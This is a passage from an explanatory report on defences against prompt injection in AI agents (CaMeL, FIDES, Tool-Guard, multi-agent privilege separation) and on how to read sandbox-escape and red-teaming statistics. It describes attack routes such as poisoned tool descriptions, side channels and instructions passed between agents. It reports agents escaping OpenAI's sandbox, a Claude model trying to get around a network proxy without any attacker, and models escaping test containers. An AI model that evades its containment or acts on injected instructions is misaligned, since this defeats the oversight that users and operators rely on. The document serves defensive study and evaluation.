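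Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's actions the program takes. If a program pays invoices marked as due and files the rest, whoever writes an invoice can decide whether it is paid or filed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of the guarantee. A user who relies on the guarantee should therefore be comfortable with every branch of the program, including those she expects it never to take.

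The guarantee also holds only if the trusted information is trustworthy. A user may paste a stranger's text into her request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, and the planner will then treat it as hers. Attackers can also use tool descriptions. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo setting, choosing tools that agents rarely use. The altered descriptions contained instructions for the planner to call a different, more sensitive tool first, such as one that sends money. The attack could work even if the agent never used the altered tool. It succeeded fairly often against all five defences they tested on GPT-4o, including Progent.

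CaMeL was not one of the five, but its planner reads tool descriptions before it writes the program, so a malicious description could add a step to the plan. A data policy might still stop that step. Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, looks for proposed calls that don't fit the user's request or whose arguments come from neither the request nor earlier results. It moves suspicious tools to a separate list and has the planner choose from each list in isolation, so descriptions on one list can't influence choices from the other. In their tests, it cut successful attacks to a negligible level and used about one and a half times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

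Data can also leak in ways the labels don't capture. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two of these side channels. In the first, an outsider can observe something that depends indirectly on a private value. For example, if a program contacts a website only when a bank balance is above a certain amount, the website's owner learns something about the balance even though nobody sent it. In the second, the attacker triggers an error and learns something from whether the program stops.

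Garby and colleagues later found a related weakness in the interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe. When an untrusted condition causes the program to skip a line that would have changed a value, the interpreter can leave that value labelled as trusted, even though the condition determined it. Such errors are more worrying than a slow leak, because a policy that checks a wrong label will allow a call it should refuse. Developers could make the interpreter track more of these dependencies, but it would then be larger and harder to verify.

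The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only produce misleading text. If a poisoned document leads the quarantined model to write a false summary, that does not violate CaMeL's guarantees.

### CaMeL's cost and an adaptive test

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

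Those results came from AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a model that rewrote each injection up to six times, using only reports of which earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which plans in advance but uses a model to approve changes to the plan. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

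Better wording helps an injection get past a filter or a model that judges it, but CaMeL's planner never reads the injected text. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording can't defeat such designs as long as the policies are correct.

However, the attacker in the test didn't know which defence was in use. Someone who knew that an agent ran CaMeL could look for a gap in a policy, a branch in the agent's code that they could steer, or a side channel. The test is good evidence that CaMeL withstands attempts to persuade the model, but weaker evidence that it withstands attacks designed for it.

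### Two labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, also tracks the flow of data. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result gets the least trusted integrity label and the strictest confidentiality label.

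For example, if an agent writes a quote using a stranger's email and the company's internal price list, the quote is both untrusted and confidential. An integrity rule could stop any account number in the quote from becoming the recipient of a payment, and a confidentiality rule could stop the agent from sending the quote outside the company. A system that tracked only one of these labels would miss one of the two attacks.

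Narisetty and colleagues compare such labels to Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. In one version of that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. Under that rule, an agent that had read a stranger's email could not authorise a payment without a trusted source's approval.

FIDES runs its checks as fixed code in the part of the agent that plans the next call, whereas CaMeL runs them in an interpreter that executes a finished program. Developers have to adopt a new planner to use FIDES and rewrite the agent to use CaMeL, so both are harder to add to an existing agent than Progent. Narisetty and colleagues' comparison lists no headline figure for FIDES's overhead to compare with CaMeL's.

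All such systems depend on someone assigning the first label correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES as deployed treats unlabeled data as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and one overlooked data source could defeat checks that otherwise work correctly.

### Separate environments and separate tools

IsolateGPT (Wu et al., 2025) runs each application that an assistant uses in its own execution environment and limits how data can pass between applications. An injection that arrives through a recipe app, for instance, doesn't automatically reach the part of the assistant that handles the user's bank account. The separation helps much less if one application has everything the attacker needs, such as an email application that reads strangers' messages, stores private ones and can send both.

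The remedy for that case is to divide the tools between agents within the application. Cheng and Tsao (2026) did this with an email assistant in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. Their reader agent sees the emails and can only store a summary. Their actor agent reads the summary and can send email, but never sees the original emails.

The attacks came from a public Microsoft contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Contestants submitted 461,640 attempts. After filtering and removing duplicates, Cheng and Tsao had 22,899 attacks that had worked in the contest's first phase. They tried these on a single OpenClaw agent built on GPT-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then ran those 649 against three defended versions.

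| Version | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that puts emails into a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

The structured summary has fixed fields for the sender, subject, main points and actions to take. Used on its own, it failed most often when the attacker wanted budget figures as well as an email, and 28.3% of those attacks succeeded. The single agent still had the tool for sending email and had read the attacker's full text before filling in the fields.

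This design is less strict than Willison's. His privileged model receives only variable names, but Cheng and Tsao's actor reads the reader's summaries. In the full version, 63.7% of those summaries contained injected content. A filter searched them for warning signs such as email addresses, but the researchers had set it to record the signs without blocking anything. The full version therefore stopped the attacks because the actor didn't act on the injected content it received, so the protection still depends on how a model behaves.

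The comparison probably also makes all three versions look somewhat safer than they are. The researchers selected attacks that had succeeded once against the single agent, and some might have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. None of the attacks targeted an agent with a separate reader, so the zero applies only to attacks written for other designs. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, also don't report how well the two agents handle ordinary email. The benchmark tasks were mainly summaries, so the assistant rarely had a legitimate reason to send anything.

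The gap between 92 and 2 successes is still hard to explain by chance or selection, since both versions faced the same attacks. Taking the email tool away from the agent that reads the emails did far more to stop the attacks than reformatting the text.

### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it knows what the agent will find. Most AgentDojo tasks allow this. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the planner can foresee that the agent will need to read the file and then send the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan along the way.

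Their own benchmark consists entirely of tasks that do. A shopping agent, for instance, may find that a website wants it to log in first, or to enter a code that has just arrived by email. The 60 tasks are also longer, with an average of 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 on AgentDojo, and involve more tools. These are the results for agents built on GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model:

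| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. Its perfect security score means little here, because an agent that completes none of the user's tasks will rarely complete the attacker's either. Tool Filter, which IsolateGPT inspired, removes tools that seem irrelevant to the user's request. It fails for much the same reason as CaMeL, because some of those tools turn out to be necessary later.

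DRIFT's better result suggests that letting a model approve changes to the plan recovers some of the lost work. But that model has to judge requests that come from untrusted text, so the added flexibility seems to make it harder to resist persuasion. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks, the attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on GPT-4o mini.

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn may overstate its difficulty in normal use, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, while real workloads also include simpler ones. The test set-up may also have contributed to the result. CaMeL's planner needs the format of a tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results in their own benchmarks only after adding these formats to the tool descriptions. If AgentDyn's tool descriptions lacked them, some of CaMeL's programs would have failed for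 that reason alone.

Ma and colleagues offer a useful way to sort a workload. They divide requests into three types:

- The user states the action and all its details, such as a change to a specific new address.
- The user states the action but leaves a detail to outside content, such as the recipient of a payment.
- The user leaves the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

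With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for every type. But on many of the open tasks, they did so by permitting only tools that read data, which would also have stopped the agent from doing the legitimate work.

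CaMeL fits the first type well. The second type needs a policy or a user that can tell good values from bad ones. The third conflicts with the basic design, because whoever writes the to-do list is supposed to decide what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the modest example of an agent that reads an email and adds an event to the calendar if the email is a meeting request. They think the deepest open problem in the field is determining which tasks of this kind can be secured. Existing systems mostly ask the user to approve the action.

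The developer's patch review falls in between. A planner could write a program from her request that fetches patch 418, runs the tests, has the quarantined model review the patch, and posts the review on patch 418. The commit message could not add a step that reads her cloud key or redirect the comment to patch 431, but it could still cause a false review.

If the tests failed because a library was missing, the program would stop unless the planner had foreseen the problem. An ordinary coding agent would install the library and try again. The developer would still need a sandbox for the patch's own code. The planner would also need specific tools for these steps, since CaMeL's principle did little for the shell-only agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

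### How trust leaks between agents

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in every agent still doesn't protect the whole group.

In a demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator has two subordinates, one that can query a database and one that can send Slack messages and emails. All three agents run CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An attacker has placed an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

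The database agent returns the records, which include the injection. Neither its planner nor the coordinator's planner reads them. The coordinator's program then has the quarantined model summarise the records and inserts the summary into a written request to the notification agent. That agent treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user. Its planner reads the summary, finds the injected instruction, and writes a program that sends both the Slack message and the email.

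Each agent's own guarantee held, because each followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted. But the text became trusted by moving from one agent to the next, which the researchers call boundary laundering.

They also prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy of at least two agents where one has a tool that returns untrusted data, provided that users can ask an agent to pass the result of one call on to another agent. If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, it can put the data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, it can return the data, and the superior can include it in the next instruction. In either case, some request will let untrusted text into an agent's plan.

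Multi-CaMeL addresses this by giving agents two separate channels. One carries a written instruction, which the receiving planner reads. The other carries data that the planner can refer to by variable name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels travel with the data. In the example, the coordinator would tell the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, and the summary would arrive through the second channel.

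To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
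| Mean | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Judging from the percentages, only about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. All of them relied on boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them. The benchmark's attackers were not trying to exploit this weakness, so attackers who did try could succeed much more often.

Successful attacks fell to zero even though none of these runs used data policies, which suggests that nearly all the attacks needed to add an action. The results therefore don't show how the system would handle an attacker who only supplies a false address. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark can measure only the defence's drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

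Using CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced success by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more of what can happen, so the loss may shrink over time, although the pattern was not perfectly consistent.

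Most failures occurred because it became clear only after a tool call that an agent needed another step. Other failures were harder to notice, such as when a subordinate couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar dates or a similar machine. The coordinator's planner had already written its program and, because it was kept away from untrusted text, never received the reply, so the program used the wrong data. An ordinary agent would have received the reply and could have caught the substitution.

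Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior and messages pass only between superior and subordinate. Agents that share a memory, post to a common message board or email one another have no single point where an interpreter can separate instructions from data. OpenAI's agents communicated this way through their shared package cache.

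## How containment is tested and what the figures mean

Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, which has a separate reader and actor, stopped all 649 attacks they tried. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once from every badly secured container in SandboxEscapeBench. Neither result measures how likely a particular company's agent is to leak its data.

In the formula for expected loss, *p* is the chance that an attempt hijacks the agent, and *e* is the chance that a hijacked agent gets past the boundary. Published evidence comes in five kinds, and some of it estimates neither *p* nor *e*.

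| Evidence | What it estimates | Denominator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end injection test | *p*, or with containment switched on, *p* times the chance that a hijacked agent still achieves the attacker's goal | Attempts or scenarios | Attacks designed for this defence, unless the testers adapt theirs |
| Assumed-breach test | *e* for the chosen attacks, with *p* set to 1 | Attacks on the boundary | How often attackers hijack the agent, and attacks the testers didn't choose |
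| Escape test with planted weaknesses | *e* on a system known to have the weakness | Runs by a model told to escape | How many real systems have the weakness |
| Disclosed vulnerability | Neither, though it can show that *e* was above zero for some versions and settings | None | How often anyone used the flaw, and flaws nobody reported |
| Incident | Neither, though it shows that a failure happened and what it cost | Usually unknown | Failed attempts and unnoticed successes |

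An end-to-end test of a contained agent combines three reasons an attack can fail: the model ignores the injected text, the containment blocks the action, or the agent is too weak to carry out the attack. In their independent test of Progent, Narisetty and colleagues found that their small agent could achieve only three of six attacker goals in the office workspace even when they asked it directly.

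An assumed-breach test removes this ambiguity. The developer who reviews patches could put a worthless key in a folder that her sandbox is supposed to hide, then run a command inside the sandbox that tries to read it. She could also try to contact an address that isn't on her allowlist. If ordinary code enforces the rule, repeating the same attempt a thousand times adds almost nothing, because the result will be the same each time. She would learn more by trying other routes, such as name lookups or a connection made just after a restart. The useful denominator for a fixed rule is therefore the number of different routes tested, although nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

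Incidents show what can happen outside a planned test, but often under unusual conditions. Schneier (2026) explains in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models turn security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had removed the filters that normally stop a model from hacking. The incident is strong evidence that such models can escape from a leading developer's sandbox, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a hijacked coding assistant would do so.

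A few incident reports include a denominator. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that it monitored most internal use of the model and found attempts to get around a network proxy in less than 0.01% of completions (single model responses), or fewer than 100 per million. Some of these attempts succeeded, although no attacker was involved. The rate is hard to apply elsewhere because most completions probably never ran into the proxy, so a rate per blocked request would be more useful.

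### Why a count of vulnerabilities is not a failure rate

Marchand and colleagues cite a survey that lists more than 200 weaknesses in container software. This count doesn't show how likely a container is to fail, because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and a list of vulnerabilities includes neither.

The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders could inspect it, and it accepts reports through a disclosure programme. Both decisions lead to more reported flaws, which Anthropic can then fix. A closed product that nobody has examined may have fewer reported flaws but a higher *e*.

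Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, only Cursor treated the route through Docker's background service as a flaw that needed a fix. A buyer who compared Cursor with Codex and Gemini CLI by counting published vulnerabilities would therefore penalize Cursor for that response.

Vulnerability reports help designers locate weak points. Many of the flaws found in agent products were in proxies, name resolvers and settings files, and comparatively few were in hypervisors. Designers therefore have a reason to inspect these custom parts first. However, the pattern may partly reflect the skills of the people looking, since a settings file is much easier to test than a hypervisor.

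### Why the rates cannot be multiplied

Single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the same model escaped from its container in 49% of SandboxEscapeBench runs. The product of these rates, 2.3%, is not a meaningful estimate of how often injection attempts would end in an escape.

The 49% applies only to containers with a planted weakness. For a real system, *e* also depends on whether the system has such a weakness. Suppose one company container in fifty has a serious misconfiguration of the kind Opus 4.5 exploited every time. These misconfigurations would contribute about 2% to *e*, not 49%. The company would still have to add the risk from undiscovered flaws, which the benchmark excludes.

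The benchmark also told the model to escape. An attacker would have to give that instruction through injected text, and the agent would have to keep following it through a long and difficult attack. The 4.7% comes from tests with different goals, so it may not predict whether an agent would do so. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system. AISI, the UK institute that helped build the benchmark, also limits its claim to models prompted to escape.

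Multiplying the failure rates of several layers shows how often they will all fail only if the failures are independent. If two layers each fail in one of every 100 hijackings, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one of every 10,000. But if half of each layer's failures come from a flaw in a kernel they share, both will fail in about one of every 200, or fifty times as often.

Four of Claude Cowork's six isolation mechanisms share the guest kernel, so a single kernel flaw can undo all four. Similarly, if one proxy both checks destinations and inserts credentials, a single flaw in it can undo both protections.

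### Zero successes in 649 attacks

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of no successes in 649 attacks is

(1 − *r*)^649

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *r*)^649 = 0.05 gives about 0.46%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

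Cheng and Tsao's result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 217. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand similar emails could expect four or five to succeed. The upper bound is higher for any one type of attack. Only 173 of the attacks were attempts to steal budget figures, so the bound for those is about 1.7%.

The attacks were probably not independent either. They came from a contest where people could submit many variations on one idea, and removing duplicates does not remove near-copies. If the 649 emails contained only 50 distinct ideas, the bound would be closer to 6%. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test.

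Cheng and Tsao also express their results as a share of all 22,899 attacks in their original collection. The two successes against the version with free-form summaries are 0.009% of that total. This figure assumes that every attack that failed against the undefended agent would also have failed against the divided one. This is plausible, but they didn't run those attacks again.

A browser test of Opus 4.8 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, and none succeeded with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.23% if we count attempts and 2.3% if we count environments. The second bound is safer to use because the ten attempts in each environment are similar. With extended reasoning on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in five environments (3.9%).

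### From one attempt to a hundred

According to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

Rounding of the 0.1% figure could explain why the measured rate is lower than independence predicts, so the gap may not mean that retrying helps attackers less. A true per-attempt rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% would round to 0.1%, and independent attempts would then succeed within 100 tries between 4.9% and 13.9% of the time. A rate of 0.055% would fit the reported result almost exactly.

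The attempts were not independent. As with Opus 4.5, differences between scenarios probably lower the average, but an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts. The two published numbers are not enough to estimate the size of either effect.

Anthropic also tested computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface directly. It reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning succeeded in 0.46% of single attempts and in 7.14% of cases within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.46% chance of success, attacks would succeed within 200 attempts in about 60% of cases, and rounding is far too small to explain the difference.

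There were only 14 test cases, so 7.14% is one case. If the 0.46% is an average over all 2,800 attempts, about 13 attempts succeeded, all in that case. Its success rate would be about 6.4% per attempt, so a persistent attacker would almost certainly get through. No attack succeeded in the other 13 cases. The 0.46% average therefore doesn't describe any of the cases, and an operator would learn more from finding out why one case was vulnerable.

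With only 14 cases, each case changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points. Success in one case out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about a third. In the same tests, the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded appeared to rise from 50.0% to 57.1% when safeguards were turned on. The whole increase came from one case, in which one attempt succeeded with safeguards and none did without them.

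### When the attacker adapts to the defence

These calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed or adjusted for each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

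In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed text, measured how close it came to the goal, and revised the most promising versions. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows only the results of the automated attacks, for eight defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it tries to stop an injection | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
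| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on earlier attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

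AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The other four defences also failed. Two of them were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, where the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content.

On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every one. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a determined person.

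The researchers gave their attackers generous conditions, including a large computing budget. In attacks on detectors, the search program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone sending malicious emails would rarely get. The percentages probably count scenarios in which the search eventually found a text that worked, so they should not be compared with single-attempt rates.

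Tests with a weaker attacker gave lower figures. In Ma and colleagues' test, an attacker allowed only six rewrites beat PIGuard 28% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 71% here. The models and attacks differed, but the gap is consistent with effort and feedback helping an attacker.

Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

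### How much adaptive testing containment has had

All twelve defences try to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions or to detect when it has. If a fixed rule outside the model limits its actions, the attacker instead has to cause harm through permitted actions, influence whoever writes the rules, or find a flaw in the code.

Containment may be much harder to break than the twelve broken defences, but no one has tested it on the same scale. Narisetty and colleagues note that defences such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent got most of their results on fixed sets of attacks, as those twelve had. The existing adaptive tests each cover a small part of the problem. Progent's developers and Narisetty and colleagues both targeted the model that updates Progent's rules. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with reworded attacks that were not designed for it. Trail of Bits and OpenAI had models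 attack virtual machines, but these tests did not measure prompt injection.

Security companies also test their own systems. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes extensive tests with diverse models and states that none of the company's offensive agents has escaped its sandbox. To calculate an upper bound on the escape rate, a customer would need to know how many runs there were and how long they lasted. CrowdStrike also describes its seven layers of control as independent, which is true only to the extent that they don't share a kernel, a proxy or an administrator's account.

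Narisetty and colleagues propose a common protocol for testing systems that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy and may refine text automatically against the monitor, disguise the origin of data, persuade the user to approve an action, or leak data through side channels. Testers record the attack success rate, the tasks completed, the overhead, and how often the system asks the user for approval. The frequency of these requests matters because a monitor could achieve a low attack success rate by asking about everything, which leaves a tired user to make the decisions. The protocol would need additions to cover escapes from virtual machines and leaks through permitted websites.

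Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a defence that depends on a model can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If a defence uses fixed rules instead, and the code enforcing them is small enough, people can inspect all of it or prove that it has a certain property, as Anderson wanted for his reference monitor. Such a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided its assumptions hold.

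### Scoring the design of a sandbox

A buyer may need to compare products without any test results. In March 2026, a developer writing as georgebuilds proposed the scale that Coder's chief executive later applied to OpenAI's sandbox. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates each one for strength, from 0 to 4, and granularity, from 0 to 3. Granularity ranges from no control, through an on-off switch and lists of permitted items, to separate policies for each resource.

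Between no enforcement at 0 and the complete absence of the protected resource at 4, a 1 means that a program can simply ignore the restriction. At 2, software enforces the restriction, and at 3, the kernel does so in a way that the program cannot undo. These are the strength scores for E2B, a service that runs code in Firecracker microVMs, for Claude Code, and for a local sandboxing tool called nono:

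| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono | Claude Code with nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on memory and other resources | 4 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control of harmful actions | Not covered | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Separate scores make it harder for one strong feature to hide a weak one. E2B gets the highest mark for isolation but only a 1 for credentials, because it stores secrets where the agent can read them. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Neither E2B nor Claude Code meets that standard alone.

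The taxonomy combines products by taking the higher score at each layer. This is reasonable for finding gaps but can exaggerate the combination's strength. Claude Code with nono scores 3 at six layers, but one serious kernel flaw could defeat several of those defences at once.

Because the scores rate designs, they can also fail to reflect mistakes in the code. According to TechRadar, nearly all the scores come from product documentation, though the project includes a program that people can run inside a sandbox to check some of its claims. Wider use of that program would make the scores much more informative. TechRadar's contributor also points out that the scale doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly someone notices and revokes the agent's credentials.

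The taxonomy is still at version 1.0, and its creator has asked for corrections. Even accurate scores could not replace *e* in the formula, because they only rank mechanisms, and a score of 4 does not mean a layer is twice as safe as one with a 2.

### What a test report should state

Developers differ widely in how much they publish about prompt injection tests. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic tested injections in four settings and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered one setting, with known attacks and a single score, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. These tests measure how well a model and its safeguards resist injection, not whether a sandbox would hold if those defenses failed.

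A useful report on containment would include at least six details, each of which has changed a published result or its meaning.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Attacks succeeded in 62.8% of browser scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and 3.9% with them |
| Patch level | GPT-5.6-Cyber first escaped from a virtual machine through flaws that developers had fixed but the installed version of Debian had not |
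| Retries | In computer use without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of single attempts and 50.0% of cases within 200 |
| Token budget | Success in SandboxEscapeBench rose as models used more tokens |
| Attacker's knowledge | Success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |
| Permitted access | Red Hat's microVM leaked secrets without any escape, because it allowed all network connections |

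Testers should also define success and say who judged it. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool the models that often score such tests, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Testers should also report how much legitimate work the agent completed, since a sandbox that blocks everything would score perfectly on security.

A good report on the patch-reviewing agent might state that testers who knew the sandbox's rules tried 40 ways to send out a dummy key, and that two worked. It would also describe the test setup, a fully updated microVM with three permitted destinations and a token that could only post comments. The developer could then close the two routes that worked and test again. A report that stated only "no escapes" could describe the same sandbox, because both leaks might have used permitted connections.
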